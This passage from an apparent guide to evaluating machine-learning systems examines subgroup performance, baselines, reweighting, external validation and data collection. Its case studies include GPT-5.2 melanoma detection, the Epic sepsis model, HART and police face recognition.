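In *Evaluation of GPT-5.2 for melanoma detection across skin tones*, Frederickson, Adunyah and Wang (2026) tested GPT-5.2, a general-purpose OpenAI model released in December 2025. They used a public collection of 5,240 lesions with confirmed diagnoses and a skin-tone scale from 0 (darkest) to 5 (lightest). Only six lesions were in class 0, so they merged it with class 1. The merged class had only 111 lesions, or 92 after they removed ambiguous diagnoses. They then drew 92 lesions at random from each of the other classes.

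They concluded that performance was broadly consistent across skin tones, with no systematic decline for darker skin. Their statistical test compared F1 scores. F1 combines sensitivity with precision:

F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of malignant lesions caught, FP the number of harmless lesions flagged, and FN the number of malignant lesions missed. The published rates allow anyone to work out the counts behind the scores. These are for the task of calling each lesion malignant or benign from a dermoscopic image, a magnified view of the skin:

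| Skin tone | Malignant lesions caught | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Harmless lesions cleared | Specificity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (darkest) | 30 of 38 | 79% (64–89%) | 28 of 54 | 52% | 0.64 |
| 2 | 40 of 48 | 83% (70–91%) | 21 of 44 | 48% | 0.72 |
| 3 | 19 of 48 | 40% (27–54%) | 30 of 44 | 68% | 0.47 |
| 4 | 18 of 48 | 38% (25–52%) | 20 of 44 | 45% | 0.40 |
| 5 (lightest) | 23 of 48 | 48% (34–62%) | 28 of 44 | 64% | 0.53 |

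The model's sensitivity was 81% in the two darkest skin classes combined and 42% in the three lightest. Nobody chose this split in advance, but the gap is almost six standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The model missed a far larger share of cancers in lighter skin, so Frederickson and colleagues are right that it did not miss more in darker skin.

Part of the reason is that the model called 65% of lesions in darker skin malignant, compared with 41% in lighter skin. That raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. F1 combines the two kinds of error, but the F1 scores also differ considerably. The gap between class 2 and class 4 is about four standard errors, so it is unclear why the researchers' test found no significant differences. The mix of cancers may also vary between the classes, which could make some classes harder to diagnose.

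The gap was much smaller in the study's other task, in which the model listed its three most likely diagnoses and scored a point if one was correct. Sensitivity on this task ranged from 81% to 95%. A developer who reported only these results would miss most of the difference.

### Comparing with a baseline

A model's score for a group means little unless the developer compares it with the score of a trivial method on the same people. Suppose a disease affects 2% of one group and 20% of another, and a model is 95% accurate in the first and 88% in the second. A rule that called everyone healthy would be 98% accurate in the first group and 80% in the second, so the model improves on the rule only in the second group, even though its accuracy is higher in the first.

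The same check changes how GPT-5.2's results should be interpreted. A rule that called every lesion malignant would have an F1 score of 0.58 in the darkest class and 0.69 in each of the others. GPT-5.2 beat that rule only in the two darkest classes. The rule would be useless in a clinic, which is another reason not to rely on F1 alone.

da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, provide a larger example from outside medicine. Some researchers use language models to simulate opinion surveys, by asking a model to answer as, say, a married and employed woman of a certain age in Mexico. The team compared such answers with those of real people in the World Values Survey. There were four questions, on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust, and up to 687 demographic groups. For each group they measured the earth mover's distance between the simulated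 and real answers, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The accuracy score is 1 minus the average distance.

The models' median accuracy was 0.83. This was below the score of a baseline that ignored demographics and gave every group the same average answer, which ranged from 0.85 to 0.92 depending on the question. The models beat the baseline in only 7 of 164 comparisons. Each comparison used one version of a model, one question and one way of obtaining the answers.

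The baseline had an advantage because the researchers calculated it from the real survey answers, which a user who needed a simulation would not have. The models' answers may therefore still be useful when no survey exists, but the result shows that high accuracy is not evidence that a model captures how groups differ.

Suppose that 60% of one group and 40% of another would answer yes to a question. The baseline predicts 50% for both, so it is wrong by 10 points each time and its accuracy is 0.90. A model that predicts 70% and 50% also scores 0.90, but it gets the difference between the groups right. A model that predicts 40% and 60% gets the size of the difference right but reverses its direction, and it still scores 0.80.

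da Silva and colleagues therefore also measured structure. They calculated how far apart each pair of groups was in the real survey and in the simulation, and took the rank correlation between the two sets of distances. A value of 1 would mean that the same pairs were close together or far apart in both. The median was 0.06. Most of the models they tested without extra training made the groups too similar, but those that exaggerated the differences rarely put them in the right places either.

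Extra training on Mexican survey data moved the models' answers closer to the Mexican average, but their overall score for representing Mexican groups, which combines accuracy, structure and the amount of variation, fell slightly. A developer who checked only the national average would have considered the training a success.

### Recalculating the overall figure

Once the developer has a result for every group, they can recalculate the overall figure using the target population's proportions. In the running example, this lowers model 1's accuracy from 94.7% to 85.6%, because the model is only 70% accurate for group B, which makes up a larger share of the target population than of the test set. The new figure is also less certain. If the test set had 2,000 people, the margin of error would be about 1 point for the original figure and 3.6 points for the new one. Nearly all of the 3.6 points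 would come from having only 100 people in group B. Testing 1,000 people from each group would reduce the new figure's margin to 1.3 points.

To calculate overall sensitivity, the developer has to weight each group by its share of the true cases instead of its share of the population. Suppose that group A makes up 60% of the target population and group B 40%, and that 5% of group A and 10% of group B are ill. Every 1,000 people then include 30 ill people from group A and 40 from group B. If sensitivity is 92% in group A and 80% in group B, overall sensitivity is (30 × 92% + 40 × 80%)/70 = 85.1%. Weighting by population shares would give 87.2%, which is too high.

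The calculation fails if the people tested in a group differ from the rest of that group in a way that affects performance. Suppose that 80% of the people tested in group B were under 60, and that model 1 was right for 75% of them but only 50% of the older people, which still averages to 70%. If half of group B's members in the target population are 60 or older, accuracy for the group will be 62.5%, and overall accuracy will be 82.6% instead of 85.6%.

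The developer can correct this by splitting group B by age and weighting each part separately. With 100 people, however, only 20 would be over 60, and further splits would soon leave some groups empty. Weighting can't correct for a difference that nobody recorded, such as better cameras or milder illness at the test hospital. Detecting such a difference requires testing the system where it will be used.

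### Looking for groups that nobody recorded

A model may also do badly on a kind of case that the records do not label. An auditor can look for such groups by clustering, which sorts cases by similarity without predefined categories. For images, a neural network first turns each one into a list of numbers, called features. Images with similar features probably look alike in some respect, though not always one that a person would notice.

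Bissoto and colleagues evaluated this approach on 223,228 chest X-rays. They trained a model to detect enlarged hearts, then described each image using the model's predicted probability and features from CLIP, a general image model that had not been trained to read X-rays. They used a statistical procedure to group 22,263 images into 15 clusters, then assigned another 22,281 images to those clusters and measured performance on this second set, so that they did not evaluate the clusters on the same images used to form them. They used Wilson confidence intervals and a Bonferroni correction for multiple comparisons.

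| | Recorded groups | Discovered clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80–94% | 61–92% |
| Sensitivity | 39–60% | 10–98% |
| AUROC | 0.82–0.88 | 0.67–0.89 |
| Share with an enlarged heart | 10–24% | 8–61% |

Bissoto and colleagues conclude that clustering exposes larger gaps than the usual analysis by age, sex or race, but part of the increase comes from their method. If one cluster contained every image that a model flagged and no others, sensitivity there would be 100% and specificity 0% for almost any model. Something similar can happen in their clusters because they used the model's predictions to form them.

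The effect was clear in the worst cluster, where sensitivity was 98% and specificity 2%, which means that the model flagged nearly every image. About 61% of the patients in that cluster had an enlarged heart, so the model's accuracy there was also 61%. Across the other clusters, accuracy ranged from 76% to 92%, not much wider than the range for recorded groups. An auditor could check for the effect by clustering on the image features alone.

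The approach still revealed features missing from the records. When the researchers looked through the cluster with the second-lowest accuracy, they noticed many pacemakers, which the original dataset did not list. They also planted two artificial marks in some images, a hospital tag and a set of bright vertical lines, and linked both to the diagnosis. The clusters separated all four combinations of marks, while an analysis that used only one mark missed much larger gaps caused by the other. The planted marks were deliberately strong, so most real hidden groups would be harder to find.

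After finding a cluster, someone has to work out what its members share. Bissoto and colleagues compared each cluster with the recorded traits and found that the angle of the X-ray and the presence of tubes or other devices explained more than demographics did. Several clusters had no clear explanation. Two clusters that looked alike on every recorded trait differed by 24 points in sensitivity.

The clusters also depend on the features used to form them. When the researchers replaced CLIP with a version trained on biomedical images, the gaps were similar in size but the groups were different. Four of the 15 new clusters were linked to lung disease, compared with none before. One of the 15 consisted mainly of older patients, and in that cluster the model caught only 17% of enlarged hearts. An auditor should therefore try more than one set of features, ask a specialist to examine the worst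 clusters, and test any suspected cause on new cases. To test the effect of pacemakers, for example, the auditor would collect X-rays of patients with and without one and compare the model's errors.

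## Testing the system where it will be used

Internal tests can miss problems such as shortcuts, so the developer also needs to test the system on data from other times and places. A sensible order is to start with the cheapest test, which uses later records from the same site, then test on records from another site, and then on stored records from the site where the system will be used. The final test is a silent trial, in which the system runs at that site but nobody acts on its output.

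### What each test can reveal

In a later-period test, a developer might train a model on records from 2020–2024 and test it on records from 2025. The site and most of the equipment stay the same. If performance falls, either something changed over time, such as a treatment guideline, or the internal score was too high from the start. To find out which, the developer can keep some patients from the training years out of training and every other decision about the model. If the model does just as badly on them, change over time is not the cause. A stable score does not show that the model would work elsewhere, because a shortcut such as the portable X-ray machine may still predict the diagnosis at the same hospital a year later.

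A test at another site changes the staff, equipment and patients at once, so it is better at exposing shortcuts. But a fall in accuracy does not prove that the model used a shortcut, because the second hospital may see harder cases or define the disease differently. Good performance does not rule one out either, because both sites may have the same shortcut. Terespolsky, Yassi and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for Local AI Development*, cite this problem in models that detected COVID-19 on X-rays.

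If the system performs poorly on stored records from the site where it will be used, that is reason enough not to use it there unchanged, whatever the cause. Good performance is weaker evidence, because stored records are often tidier than live data. For example, staff may have entered a test result hours after they acted on it, or deleted blurred photographs.

A silent trial uses live cases, so it also tests whether the inputs arrive on time and in the right format. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that predicts whether an infant's swollen kidney is obstructed. Its AUROC was 0.90 in development and 0.50 in the first silent trial, no better than chance. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the obstructed kidney and the image format had changed. After they corrected for this, the AUROC was 0.85–0.91 in two further sets of silent-trial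 data. The first silent trial therefore did not prove that the model had learned nothing useful about kidneys.

The silent trial is also the last chance to compare predictions with outcomes the system has not influenced. Once doctors act on a warning and prevent an illness, the warning looks like a false alarm in the records. But a silent trial cannot show how staff will respond to the system or whether anyone will benefit from it.

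### Separating the causes of a fall

The three kinds of distribution shift described earlier affect different measures.

| Cause | What should stay the same | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Different mix of people | Results within each group | Overall accuracy, sensitivity and AUROC |
| Different prevalence | Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC | Accuracy, calibration and the share of positive results that are correct |
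| Changed relation between input and label | No measure is certain to | Any measure, even for people with the same inputs |

Suppose the developer of model 1 in the running example tests it at the site of use. The model is right for 92% of group A, which makes up 60% of the people there, and 62% of group B, which makes up the other 40%. Overall accuracy is 80.0%, down from 94.7% in the internal test. If accuracy within each group had stayed the same as in the internal test, overall accuracy at the site would have been 85.6%. By this calculation, the different mix of people accounts for 9.1 points of the fall, and lower accuracy within the groups accounts for the other 5.6.

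The developer could equally start with the site's group results and the old mix, which give 90.5%. Worse results within the groups would then account for 4.2 points and the mix for 10.5. Neither order is more correct. A common solution is the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every possible order. Here, that gives 9.8 points for the mix and 4.9 for the results within groups.

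To explain the 4.9 points, the developer would compare sensitivity and specificity within each group. If neither has changed, the cause is a change in prevalence. If either has changed, the group may contain harder cases, or the relation between input and label may be different. To check the relation, the developer can compare people with the same inputs at both sites. A change in prevalence alone multiplies everyone's odds of being ill by the same factor. In the earlier example, prevalence fell from 10% to 1%, which makes the factor 1/11. A patient whose risk would have been 50% at the clinic therefore has a risk of about 8% in the screening programme. If the odds have changed by different factors for different people, something besides prevalence has changed, though it may be a trait that nobody recorded.

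Researchers have automated parts of this work. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) describes two such methods. One, by Cai and colleagues, divides a loss of performance between changed inputs and a changed relation between inputs and outcomes. The other, by Liu and colleagues, looks for the kinds of case in which that relation changed most. The paper's own method explains changes in a model's average prediction, so it can be used before anyone knows the true outcomes. The paper tests it on a breast cancer model whose average predicted rate of malignancy was 25 percentage points lower for later cases than for those reported in January 1989. Most of the difference came from an increase in cases with a low score for one feature of the cell nucleus. The method doesn't show whether the predictions were still correct.

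### HART: a test on later arrests

Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, launched the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) in 2017 to support decisions about people it had arrested. HART predicts whether, within two years, someone will commit a serious offence (high risk), only a less serious one (moderate risk) or none (low risk). It combines the votes of 509 decision trees, which use 34 facts about the person, mostly age and criminal history.

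*Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini, 2018) reports the results of two tests of HART from a validation study by Urwin. The developers trained HART on 104,000 custody events from 2008–2012. For the internal test, they checked each tree on events left out of its own training sample. The later test used 14,882 events from 2013.

| | Internal test, 2008–2012 | Later test, 2013 |
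|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 68.5% | 62.8% |
| Sensitivity for high risk | 72.6% | 52.8% |
| Sensitivity for moderate risk | 70.2% | 67.3% |
| Sensitivity for low risk | 65.3% | 60.4% |
| Share of high-risk forecasts that were correct | 48.5% | 33.8% |
| Share of events followed by a serious offence | 11.2% | 11.9% |

Chance cannot explain the fall in sensitivity for high risk. The later test included about 1,765 events that were followed by a serious offence, so the standard error is little more than one percentage point. The change in the mix of outcomes does not explain the loss of accuracy either. If HART had kept its original sensitivity for each outcome, its accuracy with the 2013 mix would still have been 68.5%.

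Scantamburlo and colleagues suggest that the two samples may have differed, and that patterns HART learned from the earlier years may have become less informative. The internal test may also have been too easy. It held out individual custody events rather than all of a person's events, so someone arrested several times could have contributed to both the training and the testing of the same tree. The published tables are not enough to separate these explanations. A new internal test that kept all of a person's arrests together would show how much of the fall came from this overlap.

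The share of low-risk forecasts followed by a serious offence stayed at 2.4%, so a force that checked only this error rate would have seen no problem. Most of the additional missed cases were in the moderate-risk group, where the share followed by a serious offence rose from 4.6% to 9.6%. This matters because Durham introduced HART for a programme that offered moderate-risk offenders an alternative to prosecution.

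HART was still more accurate than simple baselines. Calling everyone moderate risk would have been right 48% of the time in 2013, and guessing at random in proportion to the outcomes would have been right 41% of the time. But the test data were four years old when the police launched the tool. A silent trial would have needed two more years for the outcomes to become known. Urwin compared HART's forecasts with officers' forecasts on 888 custody events in late 2016. Agreement was 39.9% for moderate risk and only 1.6% for high risk, but in 2018 it was still too early to tell whether HART or the officers had forecast better.

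### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, a US supplier of hospital record systems, sells a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic trained the original version on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems and reported AUROCs of 0.76–0.83. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted the model by 2021. That year, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, by Wong, Otles and colleagues, reported an AUROC of 0.63 on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

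Sepsis developed in 2,552 of those stays. At the threshold the researchers examined, the model flagged 6,971 stays, including only 843 of the 2,552 with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. About 12% of its warnings were correct. It also added little to what doctors already knew, since only 183 of the sepsis patients it caught had not received antibiotics promptly.

The comparison with Epic's figures does not show how much of the gap was due to different patients, because the result also depends on how researchers define sepsis and which predictions they count. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues examined how the timing of predictions affected the result in 77,582 stays at the same hospital. The AUROC was 0.62 when they counted all predictions made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47 when they also excluded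 predictions made after doctors had begun to test for or treat it.

The model's apparent ability to predict sepsis early therefore came largely from cases in which doctors already suspected it. Doctors everywhere order tests and drugs when they suspect sepsis, so a model that relies on those orders could score well at a second hospital too. To detect this problem, a tester has to record when each prediction became available and when staff first acted.

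Casey Ross reported in STAT in October 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model and was advising hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it.

### British police face searches

The table gives a fuller set of the National Physical Laboratory's results for the police's face-search software:

| Threshold | Sensitivity, all subjects | False-match rate, White women | False-match rate, Black women |
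|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 3.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 14.9% | 71.6% |

The false-match rate also varied by age. At a threshold of 0.80, it was 5.2% for people aged 21–29 and 0.1% for those over 41. Even at the higher threshold of 0.90, sensitivity differed by race. It was 97.9% for Asian subjects, 91.3% for White subjects and 86.9% for Black subjects.

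On these figures, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 would remove almost nine tenths of the false matches for Black women and lower sensitivity by less than two points. But Wilding and Boffey report that when police used a higher threshold, the share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Police chiefs had ordered the increase after learning of the bias in September 2024, and they reversed it the following month when forces objected.

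The laboratory's error rates do not predict such a large fall. Suppose the threshold rose from 0.80 to 0.90. For 56% of searches to produce a match at 0.80, about 55% of searches would have to be for people in the database, and 51% would still produce a match at 0.90. If the threshold had started at 0.70, 32% would still produce a match at 0.90. The authorities have not published either threshold, but the software probably behaved differently in police use than in the test.

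The differences between the test and police use described earlier suggest two reasons for the lost matches. The police database is much larger, so many of the lost matches may have been false. Police pictures are also worse, so others may have been correct matches with low scores. Even custody photographs are worse than the test's, because the test's photographers retook any that did not meet the police standard. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports that a review of searches by Police Scotland found a "sizeable portion" of custody images from 2019–2024 unusable for facial recognition. The number of lost matches does not show which reason mattered more. To find out, the police would need a sample of past searches in which they later established who the person was.

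The laboratory also left out the officers who check the matches, although the Home Office relied on those checks to keep the software's bias from affecting investigations. The inspectors who reported in November 2026 looked at police practice and, according to Bot Mutiny, found that some investigators made too few further enquiries before acting on a match, and that in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on the results. They also found that users had uploaded blurred pictures and pictures of several people. The algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

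The Home Office has chosen an algorithm from the company IDEMIA for a new national face-matching service. The National Physical Laboratory has tested this algorithm too, with similar methods and data, so its result also needs checking in police use. Earlier in November, the government promised new legal safeguards and an independent watchdog (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026).

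Results from real use can also be hard to interpret. Police in Western Australia ran a five-month trial of live facial recognition, which scans passers-by. Bot Mutiny reports that they scanned 1,380,882 faces, made 122 arrests and recorded nine incorrect alerts, or about one for every 153,000 faces and one for every 14 arrests. Civil Liberties Australia disputes how the police calculated the error rate. None of these figures measures how many wanted people the system missed. The police could measure that by adding volunteers' photographs to the watchlist and having the volunteers walk past the cameras.

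### Local tools for southern African miners

If a system fails where it is used, the people there may want to build their own. Terespolsky and colleagues make this case for software that reads the chest X-rays of former gold miners in southern Africa. Many of these miners have tuberculosis, silicosis (lung scarring caused by silica dust) or both. The two diseases can look alike on an X-ray, but the diagnosis affects treatment and compensation.

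In an earlier study of miners, the best commercial system had an AUROC above 0.98 at distinguishing diseased lungs from normal ones. When the X-rays also included cases of silicosis, with or without tuberculosis, the best result for detecting tuberculosis was 0.81. The score fell because the comparison was harder, so a test at the right site can still give too high a score if it leaves out the cases that doctors find difficult.

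Terespolsky and colleagues then ran a publicly available model on about 2,000 X-rays from miners and on an international collection that contained no African images. They mapped the images so that those the model treated as similar lay close together. International images with and without tuberculosis formed separate clusters, but the miners' images formed a single cluster in which the two kinds were mixed. Images from miners without tuberculosis lay closer to international images with it than to those without it, which suggests that the model would raise many false alarms. But the map gives no error rates, and the researchers thought their local dataset was too small for conventional statistical tests.

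They also found that halving the image resolution reduced accuracy for silicosis by up to 5% but did not harm tuberculosis detection. A developer who cared only about tuberculosis might therefore choose a resolution that makes silicosis harder to detect. The researchers argue that companies have little commercial reason to correct such problems, because silicosis is rare in most of the world. Retraining an imported model on local images may not be enough, because the model can keep biases from its original training.

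The main objection is that small sites lack the data to build or test a model properly. Terespolsky and colleagues acknowledge that good local data are scarce, and their own X-rays lacked the labels needed to check whether models were relying on the right part of the lung. If they set aside a fifth of the 2,000 images for testing, divided equally between tuberculosis, silicosis, both and neither, each category would have 100 images, and a measured sensitivity of 90% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. The real collection is less balanced because most of the miners in it have tuberculosis.

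Their evidence also concerns the failures of imported models and does not show that a locally built one does better. They note that one commercial system has detected silicosis in miners with reasonable accuracy. They propose public investment in shared, representative datasets, which would let small sites pool their images. A site that cannot train a model can still use its images to test one. Using all 2,000 images to test an imported model, again with equal categories, would shrink the margin to less than three points.

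## Choosing which data to add or rebalance

When a model does badly for a group, the usual advice is to collect more data from that group or balance the groups in the existing data. Balancing can mean oversampling, which repeats examples from the smaller group, or undersampling, which discards examples from the larger one. Neither gives the model new information, so new cases are generally better if the developer can get them.

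This advice makes sense because each further training example usually reduces a model's error less than the one before. Suppose the avoidable part of a group's error is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples from that group. In the running example, the developer has 9,500 cases from group A and 500 from group B. Another 500 cases from group A would cut that group's avoidable error by 2.5%, while another 500 from group B would cut group B's by 29%. New data may also be the only remedy if the illness looks different in group B, because a model can't learn that pattern from group A's cases.

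The calculation assumes that the model learns nothing about group B from group A's cases. If the illness looks the same in both groups, cases from either are about equally useful, so the developer already has 10,000 useful cases for group B instead of 500. Poor results for group B must then have another cause, such as blurred images or wrong labels.

### When the balance between groups matters

*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) cites mixed evidence on whether balancing subgroups in the training data helps. Idrissi and colleagues found that simple balancing greatly improved results for the worst-served group. But in studies by Weng and colleagues and by Čevora and colleagues, performance on women's medical images stayed the same, or sometimes fell, as the share of women in the training data rose.

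To find out why, the researchers used four datasets: coloured digits, chest X-rays, skin lesions and online comments. They split each dataset into two groups by traits such as age, sex, camera angle or source. For each trait, they took a model already trained on a random part of the data and retrained its last layer on 11 sets of equal size. One group's share of these sets rose from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps. They fitted a straight line to show how each group's accuracy changed with its share.

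In the three real-world datasets, the slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14. At 0.14, raising a group's share from 5% to 40% would add about five points to its accuracy. The X-ray model was equally accurate for older people whether they made up none or all of the retraining set. The skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when it was retrained without any of them.

Three common explanations did not predict which groups would benefit from more data: scarcity in the original training data, poor initial performance, and an uneven split between positive and negative cases. For example, X-rays showing tubes or other support devices made up less than 20% of the original data, but adding more of them did not help.

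Alloula and colleagues propose that balance matters when the model represents the groups separately. If ill people in both groups have similar features just before the model's last layer, and so do healthy people, then examples from one group also teach the model about the other. The researchers measured separation as the total variation distance between the two groups' features among people with the same label. If this distance is at most ε, their theorem states that

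change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy,

ignoring the direction of the changes. If ε is 0.02 and overall accuracy changes by one point, no group's accuracy can change by more than five points. For digits above and below five, the measured distance was 0.17, so the limit would be at least 34 points, which rules out very little. The theorem can therefore show that balance hardly matters for a group, but not that it does matter.

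The bound holds if accuracy means the average of sensitivity and specificity, as in the experiments, or if both groups have the same prevalence. Otherwise it can fail. Suppose the groups are equally large, and 90% of group A and 10% of group B are ill. A model that labels everyone ill and one that labels everyone healthy are both right 50% of the time overall, but the first is right for 90% of group A and the second for only 10%, even if the illness looks identical in both groups. Changing the mix of groups may also change the share of ill people in the training data, which may make the model predict illness too often or too rarely.

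In practice, groups with more separate features were more sensitive to their share of the data, even when the researchers retrained the whole model or trained one from scratch (correlations of 0.33–0.93). The evidence that separation causes this sensitivity is weaker. Training a model to bring the groups' features closer together reduced its sensitivity to balance, but the slope only fell from 0.01 to 0.

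A developer can use this method before paying for a large dataset. The developer runs a sample of labelled cases from each group through the pretrained model and compares the features. Small samples make the distance between the groups' features look too large, so the developer should also measure the distance between random halves of similar size. Alloula and colleagues tried this with two chest X-ray models, each pretrained on over a million images. The features differed most by camera angle and type of procedure, followed by age, ethnicity and sex. Balancing the training data by angle or procedure raised average group accuracy by two or three points, while balancing it by sex or race had little effect.

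These experiments changed the mix of a fixed number of examples, so they do not measure the benefit of adding new ones. They also used broad groups, and a model may be insensitive to the ratio of White to non-White people but still need more examples from a particular ethnic group. The researchers warn that others could misuse the results to avoid investing in data for marginalised groups.

### Adding data from other hospitals

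A developer who needs more cases often has to get them from another institution, whose data differ from the developer's own. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, tested the effect of adding such data, using intensive-care records from 12 US hospitals. For each hospital, they trained models on 1,000 of its own cases, then added 1,000 from another hospital and measured the change in accuracy for each ethnic group.

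Adding the same data could help one group and harm another. At one hospital, adding data from any source raised accuracy overall and for Black and White patients, but lowered it for patients whose ethnicity was recorded as "other". Adding more cases from the same hospital usually helped, but was rarely the best choice.

The researchers then looked for a rule for choosing good sources. Neither raising a group's share of the training data nor adding more cases from that group reliably improved results for that group. Similarity to the target hospital, measured with a version of the classifier test, did not predict improvement either.

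Accuracy for a minority group did tend to rise when new data reduced the mean discrepancy, which is the difference between the share of the group for whom the model predicts the outcome and the share who actually have it. If 10% of a group die and the model predicts death for 25%, at least 15% of its predictions must be wrong, so its accuracy cannot exceed 85%.

That relationship is partly arithmetic, because the same wrong predictions can raise the discrepancy and lower the accuracy. A developer also has to train a model on the added data before calculating the new discrepancy. Comparing outcome rates between hospitals takes less work. If deaths are three times as common at the second hospital because it treats sicker patients or counts deaths over a longer period, its data could make the model predict too many deaths.

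The evidence that the other rules failed is weaker than it looks, because some groups were very small. At the hospital with the smallest share of Black patients, a test set of 400 patients would include only about six Black patients. In a second dataset, adding emergency admissions to the training data of a model for urgent admissions lowered accuracy for Black patients by 4.2 points, but only 17 of the 746 urgent admissions were of Black patients.

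Tan and colleagues also recalibrated the models by adjusting the predicted probabilities to match outcomes in another 200 cases. The table shows the average change in accuracy for the best, median and worst choice of hospital to add.

| Added hospital | Black: data only | Black: recalibrated | Other: data only | Other: recalibrated | White: data only | White: recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
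| Best | +4.2% | +3.4% | +6.1% | +8.7% | +2.3% | +2.8% |
| Median | +0.6% | +1.5% | +1.2% | +0.1% | +0.7% | +2.2% |
| Worst | −4.1% | −5.9% | −3.4% | −13.0% | −3.4% | +1.2% |

The researchers conclude that new data and recalibration generally work best together. This is clearly true for White patients, but the worst results for the other two groups became worse. The 200 cases came from the same mix of hospitals as the training data, and most patients at nearly all of these hospitals were White, so recalibration may have suited White patients best. The results in the "best" rows are probably also somewhat too optimistic, because the researchers used the test results to identify the best hospital.

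### Miniature or coverage

A developer also has to choose the mix of cases. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard used US census data to compare the two kinds of representative sample, miniature and coverage. They trained linear models only on data from California to predict people's income from traits such as age, education and working hours.

Researchers drew samples of about 31,300 people from a group of about 156,500 Californians. One sample was a miniature of the state, matching its mix of age, sex and race. They drew two other samples for coverage. For the first, they gave people with unusual combinations of traits a higher chance of selection. For the second, they used a method that favours sets of people who differ from one another.

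| Training data | Mean squared error in California |
|---|---|
| All 156,500 people | 0.791 |
| Miniature | 0.792 |
| Coverage, favouring unusual people | 0.832 |
| Coverage, favouring varied sets | 0.799 |

The miniature was the best sample for predicting incomes in California. But when the researchers applied the models to the other 49 states and Puerto Rico, the sample that favoured unusual people did better than the miniature in 41 of the 50 places, with an average improvement of 4%. Training on people from Massachusetts instead produced a similar pattern.

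Adding another 125,000 people in the same proportions reduced the error by less than 0.1% (first two rows). The linear model had fewer than 20 coefficients to estimate, so 31,300 people were already enough. Such a simple model can't fit everyone well, and the mix of people in the sample determines whom it fits best. A more flexible model might lose less accuracy in California when trained on a coverage sample.

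A miniature therefore makes sense when the developer knows the target population, expects it to stay much the same and cares mainly about average performance. Coverage is better for a system that will move to new places or must work for small groups as well as large ones. If both matter, the developer can collect data for coverage and use importance weights to bring the sample closer to the target population.

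Coverage methods can still under-represent the groups a developer wants to include. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite a study in which choosing a varied set of images did not improve the balance of men and women, because the method did not treat images of men as very different from images of women. Setting a quota for each group avoids this problem.

### Estimating the gain in advance

In *Can Improved Data Representation Support AI for Health Equity?*, Vethman, Bouwman and Veenman present two plots that help a developer decide whether to collect more data from a group. They tested the plots on Lifelines, a study of 167,729 people in the northern Netherlands, using models that predict who will develop type 2 diabetes or cardiovascular disease within about five to eight years.

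The first plot shows whether the mix of groups matters. The developer takes equal numbers of people from two groups, with the same prevalence in each, and sets some aside for testing. They then train models on sets of a fixed size in which one group's share rises from 0% to 100%, and plot the AUROC for each group. Sloping lines mean the mix affects performance. If the lines are flat but far apart, the model works better for one group, and changing the mix will not close the gap.

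For cardiovascular disease, performance for people over 50 improved until they made up about half of the training data, then levelled off. Performance for younger people stayed stable until their share fell below about 40%. Performance stayed flat as the mix of sexes or education levels changed, although the model did better for one sex than the other. For diabetes, the results gave no clear reason to change the mix for any of the three traits.

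The second plot shows the effect of adding data. The developer trains models on every combination of different amounts of data from each group, such as 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100%. With XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, data from one age group barely affected how well the model predicted cardiovascular disease in the other. With logistic regression, data from older people improved predictions for younger people, but data from younger people worsened predictions for older people. Decision trees can let the effect of other inputs depend on age, which logistic regression does only if the developer adds terms for it. A developer should therefore try another type of model before paying for more data.

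The plots need a reasonable number of people from each group, so they are least useful where data are scarcest. Only 1.3% of Lifelines participants were non-Western migrants, compared with nearly 15% of the Dutch population, and Vethman and colleagues could not estimate whether more data would help this group.

AEquity is a tool for making such decisions from a small pilot sample. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, tested it on 1,024 chest X-rays, half from Black patients and half from White patients. The tool trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses each input and then reconstructs it, on samples of increasing size. From how quickly the reconstruction error levels off, it estimates how many examples a group needs. It does this for each group separately and for the groups together:

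- If the combined value is lower than each group's own value, the developer should collect balanced data.
- If the combined value is higher than a group's own value, the developer should give priority to the group that needs more examples.
- If the groups' values differ greatly for one label and not for another, the developer should consider changing the label.

The last rule worked on the health-cost records that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. Among high-risk patients, the values for Black and White patients differed significantly when the label was total cost, but not when it was the number of chronic conditions.

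On chest X-rays, collecting data as AEquity recommended reduced the gap in AUROC between Black and White patients by 29–96.5%, depending on the diagnosis. Some of these reductions were very small in absolute terms, such as from 0.3 to 0.2 points. For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, the gap narrowed, but the AUROC fell for both groups, from 0.67 to 0.63 for White patients and from 0.65 to 0.61 for Black patients.

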